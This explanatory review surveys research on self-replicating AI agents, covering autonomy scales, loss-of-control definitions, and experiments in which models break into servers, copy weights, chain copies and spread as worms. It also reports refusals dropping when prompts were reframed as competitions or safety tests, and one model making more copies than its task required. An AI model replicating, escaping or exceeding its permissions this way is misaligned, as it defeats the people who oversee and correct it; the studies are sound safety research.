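# Self-replicating AI and the dispute over full autonomy

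## What do self-replication, full autonomy and loss of control mean?

Self-replicating AI is AI software that can set up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Some researchers worry that such a system could spread onto machines whose owners never agreed to host it, keep running there, and do harm that nobody could stop by switching off one server. A common reply, the restraint argument, is that developers have strong enough reasons never to give AI systems full autonomy or the means to copy themselves. Whether this argument holds depends a good deal on what "copy", "autonomy" and "control" mean, and the meanings vary from paper to paper.

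The idea of a self-copying machine is older than AI. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how an automaton could build a duplicate of itself. It would use a stored description of itself both as instructions for building the duplicate and as data to pass on to it. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a small self-copying program that spread across the early internet and slowed thousands of computers. Modern AI models are much larger than that program, which makes them harder to move between computers.

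### What has to move to a second computer

Qwen3.6-27B is a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its core is a file of roughly 27 billion numbers, called weights, which training adjusted until the model produced useful text. At two bytes per number, a common format, the file takes up about 54 gigabytes. Anyone who has a model's weights can run a copy of it. Qwen3.6-27B is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access over the internet.

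The file does nothing until another program loads it into memory and runs the arithmetic. This step, called inference, takes more powerful hardware than most office laptops have. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran the model on an A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Even then the model only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to type. The harness executes the command, adds the result to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model for the next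 step. A model running in this loop with tools is an agent.

A second working copy of a Qwen agent needs the weights, copied across or downloaded again, and a machine with a big enough chip. Something then has to install the inference software on that machine, start it, set up the harness and supply a prompt with the goal. Air and colleagues counted a copy as successful only once it answered requests. They used a separate, harder test for whether that copy could make another.

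A lighter option is to copy the harness and leave the weights where they are. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, the harness exchanged text with OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude over the internet. Copying such a harness is quick and needs no special chip, but the copy works only as long as the company keeps responding to its requests. Closed models also have no access to their own weights in ordinary use. Air and colleagues had the Claude and GPT models they tested copy Qwen's weights instead, so strictly speaking those runs show one AI system installing another.

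### Copying a file, self-replication and ARA

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself (weights, application code and runtime environment) on other machines without human supervision. An agent that only copies a weights file to another disk has made a backup rather than a replica, because the copy isn't running.

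Even under this careful definition, "self-replication" covers very different feats. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, an agent replicated by telling a cluster's management software to start more instances of its own service, using controls the researchers had given it. The agent tested by Air and colleagues first had to break into the other machine. Both papers call this self-replication, but a high score on the easier task doesn't indicate how well an agent would do on the harder one.

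Autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, is a bigger bundle. The evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, proposed it in July 2023 as a threshold worth watching for. In the version that Kinniment and colleagues published, an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
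- install its weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape off this list. An AI system can meet the threshold without being able to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. They wanted a threshold that would still apply after the weights had been leaked or stolen, when the only open question is what a system could do with them. They argue that past this threshold it is much harder to set an upper limit on how much harm a system could do, because one has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years.

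The 2023 list also omits resisting people's attempts to remove the copies, which later versions add. Anthropic's version, which *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes, includes deceiving humans, exploiting security flaws and "surviving autonomously". Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built a set of replication tests called RepliBench, divide replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. With those additions, ARA means self-replication together with getting resources, surviving attempts at removal and adjusting to new conditions. A system could be quite good at self-replication without being able to do the rest.

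### Capability, propensity and permission

A system that can copy itself will not necessarily do so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, names three conditions for an AI system to escape human control. The system needs sufficient capabilities, meaning what it can do if it tries. It needs a harmful propensity, meaning a tendency to use those capabilities in ways people did not intend. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

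Experimenters often have to separate capability from propensity by hand. The models that Kinniment and colleagues tested sometimes refused unethical tasks. Since the aim was to measure ability, a human overseer would delete the refusal, write in a sentence agreeing to plan the task, and let the run continue. Such runs measure capability but provide almost no evidence about propensity. Zhang and colleagues' results show that models able to replicate can differ in propensity. In one scenario, two of their models replicated in every trial, but one always made more copies than the task needed and the other never did.

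Permission is the access and authority people have given a system, such as an internet connection, a cloud account, or the right to run code or spend money. Bengio and colleagues contrast a customer service chatbot, which has no opportunities to replicate, with an agent that has some because it can access cloud computers. Both could use the same underlying model.

Permission and opportunity overlap, but an agent can have an opportunity that nobody meant to give it, for example through a badly guarded password. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, where opportunity depends on whether an attempt would get past the safeguards. METR was looking for a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. That can happen inside a developer's own data centre, without any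 weights leaving it.

### Autonomy as a scale

People have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels used for self-driving cars. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and it names each level after the user's role.

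| Level | The user's role | How the work goes | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on request | Everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Pause it and request changes, perhaps without a way to take over |
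| 4 | Approver | The agent gets in touch only when stuck or before consequential steps | Approve, reject, supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate each level of their scale with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout. At level 1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at level 5 the user asks once and gets back a finished report. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so developers can keep a very capable agent at level 2. An agent with limited capabilities can also be highly autonomous. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator could run unsupervised for months with little risk.

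This view suits the restraint argument, since people can decline to make a design decision. But in this dispute, full autonomy lies slightly beyond the end of the scale. It means that the system acts without human approval and that no one can stop or correct it. Feng and colleagues describe their level 5 agents as fully autonomous but still give the user an off-switch. As long as that switch works, even level 5 is a form of delegation, in which people hand over a task but keep the right to take it back.

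An agent can take that last step by replicating itself, with no change to its design. An off-switch stops only the copy it is wired to. Air and colleagues point out that once an agent has spread, it can't be contained at any single point, and someone has to disable every copy.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of competing definitions, concludes that fully autonomous agents do not yet exist. It also presents a different five-level scale with a much more demanding top level, at which a system performs all tasks "without oversight or control". The conclusion is surely right by that standard, but already doubtful by a looser one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, points to projects in which agents earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. These agents are nowhere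 near able to perform all tasks, but they are independent enough to matter here, and they show that an agent can become independent well before it is generally competent.

### Losing control, suddenly or gradually

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People can then no longer direct, correct or shut down the systems. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is and how bad it would be. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

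Loss of control can be sudden or gradual. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering, contrasts a quick, overt takeover with threats and weaknesses that accumulate over years until some event triggers the loss of control.

A second distinction, between active and passive loss of control, is often confused with the first. In active loss, the AI system works against the people overseeing it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes passive loss as people delegating important decisions, because of competitive pressure or trust in the system, until those decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee in practice. Passive loss will usually be gradual. Active loss could be sudden or gradual, since an agent could undermine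 control slowly by quietly gathering money and copies of itself over two years. Two of the fullest reviews of the evidence, by Uuk and colleagues and by Bengio and colleagues, concentrate on active loss and cover passive loss less.

Uuk and colleagues summarise a classification of loss of control by Charlotte Stix and others, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. An event that is low on both counts is a "deviation", one that is severe but stoppable is "bounded" loss of control, and one that is severe and persistent is "strict" loss of control. The classification has no name for an event that does little harm but is very persistent, such as a self-copying agent that nobody can fully remove and that mostly wastes electricity.

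Self-replication and loss of control can also each occur without the other. A researcher who watches an agent copy itself between two lab servers has not lost control, and a government that slowly stops understanding the systems it relies on can lose control even if none of them copies itself.

### Three routes to a replicating AI outside human control

An AI system could begin replicating beyond human control in three ways. Someone with authority over it, normally the developer or a business running it, could give it the necessary independence. Someone else could release it using public, leaked or stolen weights. Or the system could take that independence without anyone's permission.

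Each item on this list appears in the literature, though not in exactly this form. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes people passively ceding control from AI systems actively undermining it, and adds that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems. Air and colleagues separate AI worms that humans launch on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative. Bengio and colleagues mention that someone might launch such a worm out of malice, emotional attachment to AI systems, or a belief that less human control over AI would be good.

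The restraint argument is about what developers will choose to permit, so it applies directly only to the first route. A stranger who downloads an open-weight model needs no permission from its developer and can give the agent whatever access the stranger has. An agent that takes its independence has, by definition, gone beyond what anyone allowed. Restraint can still help indirectly in both cases. If a developer keeps its weights private and guards them well, outsiders have less to release, and tight permissions leave a misbehaving agent with fewer openings. But these benefits depend on security and monitoring, which can fail even when a developer sincerely wants to keep an AI system contained.

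The argument can't safely rely on the first route either. Competition may make it expensive for developers to hold back. And a developer that would refuse outright to grant full autonomy might still hand over one task after another, each with an off-switch, until switching the systems off would shut down much of the company.

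## Can today's AI systems copy themselves?

AI systems can copy themselves in test environments. Since late 2024, researchers have watched language models set up working copies of themselves, at first on machines the models could already use and later on machines they had to break into. In nearly all of these experiments, a person told the model to copy itself. The researchers had also prepared the machines, some much more than others, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows how much of the work was left to the model.

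### Early tests without a break-in

The first attempts mostly failed. In 2023, agents built by Kinniment and colleagues completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks. Google and OpenAI later tested their own models, including Gemini 1.0 and o1, and took the results as a sign that self-replicating AI was still far off.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai came to the opposite conclusion in December 2024. It tested two models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. The team put each model in a harness and told it to replicate. The Llama agent produced a separate, running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the Qwen agent did so in 90%. This seems odd, because both models were weaker than the ones Google and OpenAI had tested. The harness probably explains a good part of the result,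 since it let the agents read an error message and try something else.

In March 2025 the same team published a wider study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. It covered 32 AI systems, 11 of which replicated themselves. Some of the 11 used models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer.

Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, so a common reaction was that AI self-replication was nothing new. The Morris worm of 1988 was far better at spreading than any of the Fudan agents. But a virus follows instructions its author fixed in advance and fails when a machine is set up in a way the author didn't foresee, while an agent can work out what went wrong. Whether that makes an agent more dangerous than an ordinary virus depends on how well it copes with unfamiliar machines, which the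 Fudan trials hardly tested.

The Fudan experiments also did not test whether the agents could gain access to another machine. As Air and colleagues point out, the agents had direct access to the copy's destination. They didn't have to rent a server, guess a password or get past any defence. Their success rates cover only installing and starting a model, which a system administrator might do on an ordinary working day.

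The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, split self-replication into smaller tasks. Its benchmark, RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025), has 86 tasks in 20 families. Of the seven leading models the institute tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

This score is more lenient than it sounds because it counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of being credited with the task. That is reasonable when measuring the threat from an attacker who can retry freely, but far too lenient for an agent whose first mistake would expose it.

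The models did well at obtaining computing power, such as by navigating a cloud provider's website. They did worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. One of the harder tasks was to deploy copies across a network, followed by a test of whether a copy could do the same. None of the seven models could yet do every component, and the institute warned that even a model that could do them all might fail to combine them. An agent that gets each of ten steps right nine times out of ten will finish the sequence only about a third of the time, unless it notices and repairs its errors.

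According to Air and colleagues, scores on the institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### Breaking in first

By the spring of 2026, one group had shown that agents could install copies of themselves on machines they could already use, and other researchers had shown that agents could hack. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, published a study by Air and colleagues that combined the two.

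In most trials, one simulated computer held the agent and a model file, and a second computer on the same closed network ran a small web application with a single deliberate flaw. The team prompted the agent to take control of the second computer, get a working model running there, and not stop early. The agent had to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it without help, then transfer the very large model file, install the inference software and start the model. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, using several wordings of the prompt and four kinds of flaw.

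The table gives results for the first and most thoroughly tested target. The last column, which includes runs where the model refused, is calculated from the counts Air and colleagues publish.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copy, refusals left out | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
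| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 of 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, nine months later. The samples are small, but chance can't account for a jump of that size, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. The two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters are one generation apart, and the older one never produced a working copy while the newer one did so in four of 31 runs.

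Between generations, the closed models improved mostly at completing the long, fiddly installation that follows a break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and GPT-5 did so in 45 of 47, but both usually failed afterwards. Opus 4 transferred the model file in only 8 runs and had a working copy in 2. GPT-5 transferred the file 20 times but never got the model started. Opus 4.6 gained control about as often as its predecessors, but it transferred the file in 35 runs and ended with a working copy in 29. The targets were too easy to show whether the closed models had also become better at breaking in.

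The break-in was still an obstacle for the smaller Qwen models. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 28 of its 48 runs. It went on to the installation in 27 of those and copied the file every time, but the copied model started in only 16. Air and colleagues attribute most late failures among the agents that complied to timeouts and to agents reaching the limit on how much text they can take in at once, rather than to a lack of capability. That seems too charitable, because an agent that loses track of a long job halfway through will also do so outside the laboratory.

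Comparisons across model families need more care than those within one. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both score 33%, but the equal scores don't establish equal skill, although Air and colleagues describe the smaller model as having caught up. The two did different jobs in different harnesses. GPT-5.4 had to do everything in a single session, and the model it had to install takes up about 119 gigabytes. Qwen3.6-27B could hand the installation to a second agent with a fresh memory, and it was moving its own, much smaller file.

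### What the closed models copied

The Claude and GPT models were installing Qwen3.5-122B rather than copying themselves, so the 81% rate applies only to the first installation. If Opus 4.6 installs Qwen3.5-122B on another computer, the new agent has Qwen's abilities. In the same test, Qwen3.5-122B replicated in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse. To spread as itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's data centres and then find machines powerful enough to run them. The experiment tested neither step.

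The researchers included closed models as a preview of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. That is reasonable, and it makes the trend more worrying than any single score, because an open-weight model as capable as Opus 4.6 could copy itself in full. The newest closed model in the table came out in March 2026, so the figures are probably too low for the best current models.

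In a small share of the runs, the agent recognised the model as publicly available and downloaded a new copy from a public site instead of copying the file from its own machine. Nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often. Blocking unusually large transfers between two computers would not have stopped these copies.

### Do the refusals count?

GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and Air and colleagues left those runs out of their main figures. Counting refusals lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%.

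The better figure depends on the question. A measure of capability should exclude refusals, since they are evidence of propensity. The last column shows how often such a request works when an ordinary user types it in. A determined attacker would get closer to the higher figure. Air and colleagues found that the refusals were inconsistent and often disappeared when the prompt presented the task as a competition or a safety test. Users of an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

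The refusals can be shallow, varying widely even when the job is essentially the same. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second, and 78% of the time against the third. The researchers suspect that the third target's name, which appeared in the prompt, caused the high rate there.

Leaving out refusals can also distort a comparison. If a model refuses the requests that look most like a real attack, the remaining runs could be easier or harder than average. There is no simple correction for this, which is a reason not to make much of the gap between, say, 13% and 19%.

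### Three copies in a row

Self-replication would be hard to stop if copies could make further copies, though a single copy isn't much of a threat. Air and colleagues tested in two ways whether a copy could copy itself.

In the first, they saved the state of a computer on which an agent had installed a model, then used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9% of these second-round runs. In the third round, it succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, or 6 of 421 runs with refusals included. If the rounds are independent, the chance of three copies in a row at these rates is about one in a thousand (19% times 9% times 6%). An agent could make more than one attempt at each step, so this figure is too low as a forecast, but the model was still a long way from spreading reliably.

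The second test ran without pauses. The team rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put flawed web applications on three of them. They gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first server and left it alone. The agent broke into the second server, copied its weights and harness to it, passed on the original prompt and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third server, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each target server had a different kind of flaw, and the prompt contained no information about the later ones. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it while the last copy was still running and able to continue.

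This is the clearest case so far of an AI system replicating in the full sense, copying its own weights and harness with no human involvement after the first instruction. It was a single successful chain, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would. The researchers had also set up each server with a suitable chip, an exploitable flaw and the address of the next server.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the applications also had no firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no monitoring for intruders. Each one contained the login details for the computer it ran on, and anyone who exploited the flaw could reach them. Real applications rarely do this, and a real attacker would normally need several more steps. They reply that other research already covers hacking ability and that their contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This is a good defense of the installation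 results, which don't depend much on how the agent got in, but not of the combined rates, which would be lower against any target that somebody had tried to protect.

The researchers think that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding targets. The agent needs a server that it can reach over the internet, with a flaw it can exploit and a powerful enough chip, and few servers meet all three conditions. The experiments didn't include a search for such servers.

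### A worm on a mixed network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), a study led by the University of Toronto, addressed part of this problem. The researchers built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. They released it on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm had no prior information about the network's layout or which machine had which weakness.

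Most of those machines were too weak to run a language model, so the worm installed only its harness on them, and the harness sent queries to a captured machine that had a model. On machines with a good enough chip, the worm installed a copy of the model itself. Because the model ran on stolen hardware, no company could cut off the worm's access to it.

The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human involvement. On average the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained privileged access to 23.1 machines and placed working copies of itself on 20.4 of them. The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations and about five in a typical run.

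The 20.4 machines are 62% of the network's 33. Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but the 23.1 machines it exploited are 70%. They seem to have divided the number of machines exploited by the number of weaknesses found. This error doesn't affect the conclusion. More importantly, the 20.4 copies weren't all complete replicas in the sense that Air and colleagues use, because the copies on weak machines depended on a model elsewhere.

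The worm did much better than earlier tests of small models suggested it would. Guan and colleagues believe that such models reason well enough for this kind of work but don't know enough technical facts, and that a good harness can supply the facts when the model needs them. Their harness divided the attack into phases, gave the model several specialised prompts before each decision, and kept a record of what the worm had discovered. Palisade had used general-purpose harnesses without tuning them, so its rates probably understate what a skilled team could achieve with the same models. The Toronto result owes much to the people who designed the harness, and an agent trying to replicate without one would have less help.

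The best evidence that the worm could adapt comes from three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, so the model couldn't have memorised how to exploit them. The worm read the public security notices while it was running and worked out attacks from them. Earlier worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, and installing the right updates was enough to stop them.

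As in the Palisade study, the researchers had planted the weaknesses. They chose ones common in real corporate networks, which makes the test more realistic than an invented puzzle. But a worm spreads easily through a network with flaws throughout, so the 62% figure is a poor guide to how far it would get in a well-maintained one. The team also gave the worm no means of hiding, to avoid building something useful to criminals. The experiment therefore can't show how the worm would fare against defenders who were looking for it. They might catch this version quickly, but a criminal's version would presumably be harder to catch.

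Outsiders can't easily check the work yet. Guan and colleagues left some details of the harness out of the paper, and they are withholding the code while the university sets up a way for vetted researchers to apply for it. This is surely the right decision for a working worm, but it means that only one team's account supports the figures, whereas Palisade has published its set-up and the records of its runs.

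### Doing without a data centre

Both of these studies needed at least some machines with powerful chips. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether cheap household electronics would be enough in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). Their post got far more press attention than the earlier work, and much of the coverage conflated three experiments that measured different things.

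In the first experiment, which was about hardware, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, so they put a few of the model's layers on each box. Connected, the boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word), or about an hour for a 1,000-word answer. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the researchers did the installation themselves. The experiment shows that such boxes can hold a fairly capable model between them, but it provides no evidence that an AI system could arrange this for itself.

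In the second experiment, the AI did the installation itself. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had to get another small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, running on nine types of hardware, from a hobbyist's circuit board to a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. It succeeded on eight. Running a language model at home is difficult because every combination of chip, driver and operating system seems to fail in its own way. In Palisade's earlier tests, most of the closed models had failed at installation, even though the servers were all much alike.

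The researchers also let the small models leave notes for later copies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that success at the installation task then rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. Successive copies could apparently improve just by writing down what had gone wrong, which is a modest form of the adaptation in "autonomous replication and adaptation".

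The third experiment combined the steps. The researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, isolated them behind a firewall, and started an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, transfer a model to each and get it running. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tried as the worm's controller that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven of the eight in the fifth. Zhou and Freeman write that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also do it, while models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

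### What the critics got right

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the worm, the prompt had told it to spread, and the machines had no login to get past.

He is right about the hacking, because the machines accepted connections without a password. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that this makes their result an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. Some cheap devices are that badly protected, but the test can't show how many of them the worm would get into.

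He is also right about self-replication, if the term keeps its strict meaning. The model that spread from machine to machine was a small one with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2, which made the decisions, is far too big for a TV box. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) notes that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server the whole time. If somebody had switched off that server, the spread would have stopped, because the small models left behind were not good enough to carry on. Palisade's Claude runs show the same gap, with one AI system installing another that is less able than itself. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge this in a line that Saxton quotes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026): "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

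"Engineered to succeed" goes too far, though, because most of the models failed the test. The smaller models failed despite having the same easy access and the same instruction. The test does measure whether a model can keep a long installation on track across several unfamiliar machines.

Kurtzer's complaint that the researchers told the AI to spread applies to almost every experiment in this field. The instruction is appropriate if the worry is that a criminal will release a self-copying agent, because the criminal would give it too. But these experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI system will start copying itself unprompted, which has to be studied by looking at how models behave when nobody has asked them to replicate.

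The weaknesses of the Anthropic study do not undermine the whole case that AI systems can copy themselves. Palisade's chain of three copies involved breaking into machines, and the model that spread also made the decisions. In the Toronto study, the model directing the attacks ran on captured machines. Anthropic's experiments add evidence about cheaper hardware, but to get it, the researchers had to leave out some of what the other two teams had already shown.

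### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman measured how fast small models had been improving and projected the trend forward. If it holds, they write, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026, and small models that replicate by carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". According to the Dispute Index, they call the date a rough estimate.

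As of early December 2026, that deadline is a few weeks away. A proper test would repeat the eight-machine experiment with a newer small model as the controller and check whether it reaches all the machines about as often as GLM-5.2 did. The Dispute Index's timeline of the affair, last updated on 19 October, lists only the original publication and no repeat.

On a looser reading, the forecast had come true before Anthropic made it. Qwen3.6-27B has fewer than 30 billion parameters, and in May it copied itself across three servers, breaking into each one. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tests used different hardware. Palisade's servers were standard machines with data-centre chips, where installing a model is fairly routine, and the agent could split the job in two. Anthropic's small models had to work with emulated TV boxes. So the forecast is really about how soon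 small models will copy themselves on cheap and awkward hardware.

Extending the trend line by a few months is reasonable, and the jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 suggests that this kind of ability can arrive quickly once a model stops failing at the last steps. This also makes the date hard to predict. When success requires a dozen correct steps in a row, a small gain in reliability at each step can turn near-constant failure into frequent success, and the trend in average scores doesn't show exactly when that will happen.

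Even if a 30-billion-parameter model passes the test on time, it won't fit on one TV box. It would have to link about 15 of them, as Anthropic's researchers did by hand, and would then run at about a thousand words an hour. Whether a model that slow could spread or last is a separate question from whether it can copy itself. The models that do fit on one cheap device are much weaker. After reading Anthropic's post, Saxton installed a Google model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls part of his house. The computer has 4 gigabytes of memory, like the TV box. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it was allowed to operate. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

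## Could copies outside human control survive, spread and do serious harm?

A single working copy on somebody else's machine is a nuisance, but copies become dangerous if they multiply faster than people remove them. For that to happen, each copy must produce, on average, more than one successor before it disappears. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infectious diseases and call it the reproduction number. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's researchers borrowed this idea when they suggested that an AI worm would die out by itself if defenders could hold the number below one.

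### Copying against removal

Suppose that every copy makes new copies at a steady rate b, and that people remove copies at a steady rate d, both per day. A population that starts with N₀ copies then has, after t days, about

N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t)

copies. It grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if d is larger.

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on cheap household devices to have a doubling time of days. If it doubles every three days when nobody interferes, b is about 0.23, and one copy becomes about a million after 20 doublings, or 60 days. The table shows what happens to the same worm when people interfere.

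| Average life of a copy | Successors per copy | Expected copies after 60 days, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| No removals | No limit | 1,050,000 |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 140,000 |
| 10 days | 2.3 | 2,600 |
| 4.3 days | 1 | 1 |
| 3 days | 0.7 | Close to zero |

If copies last about 4.3 days on average, they are removed as fast as new ones are made, and the population stops growing. Defenders can therefore eliminate the population without catching every copy at once, as long as they remove copies somewhat faster than new ones appear and keep doing so for a long time. If copies lasted three days on average, a population of a million would still take about four and a half months to shrink to its last copy.

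Luck matters a lot while there are few copies. In this model, even when a single copy's line would grow on average, it has a d/b chance of dying out. For copies that live ten days, that chance is 43%. If ten were released at once, at least one line would nearly always survive.

Real rates don't stay constant. A worm infects the easiest machines first and then slows down, and defenders usually get better at removing it once they know what to look for. The laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built reached about 20 machines in a week, doubling roughly every day and a half. But its network had only 33 machines, so it couldn't have kept that pace for another week.

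A public simulator from Palisade Research, built from the success rates and copying times in its own experiments, gives much faster figures. According to the website Live in the Future, it gives 13,000 copies within twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 under ideal conditions, a doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade stresses that this is an upper bound, not a forecast. The bound is very loose, because nobody was defending the servers in the experiments, and Opus 4.6 was installing a weaker Qwen model on them, so later generations would have been slower.

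### What every new copy needs

A rogue population has to get hold of weights, pay for or steal machines to run them on, move the weights there, and avoid removal long enough to repeat the process. Each step limits b or raises d.

Open-weight models are free to download. For the strongest closed models, getting the weights out of the developer's data centre is probably the hardest step. An early rogue population would therefore most likely run on weaker models than its opponents could use.

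A copy that rents its machines has to earn enough money to keep running. If a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour, the copy needs $48 a day, and twice that to run a second copy as well. It also needs an account with a cloud company, which the company can close.

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario about self-copying AI, assumes that most rogue copies would fund themselves with human help. In the story, people send agents out with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more, and 70% of the rogue population does nothing but make money. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026. That number is a guess, but the economic reasoning behind the scenario may be sound.

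Guan and colleagues point out that a worm running on stolen hardware costs its author nothing for each new infection. However, data-centre chips are expensive and their owners tend to monitor them, so copies running on stolen chips may soon be lost. Copies on rented chips would attract less attention and last longer, provided somebody paid the bill, but each new copy would add to that bill.

The weights are also large, about 119 gigabytes in most of Palisade's tests. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said moving so much data through a monitored company network would look suspicious. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly self-replicate at present because it needs too much hardware.

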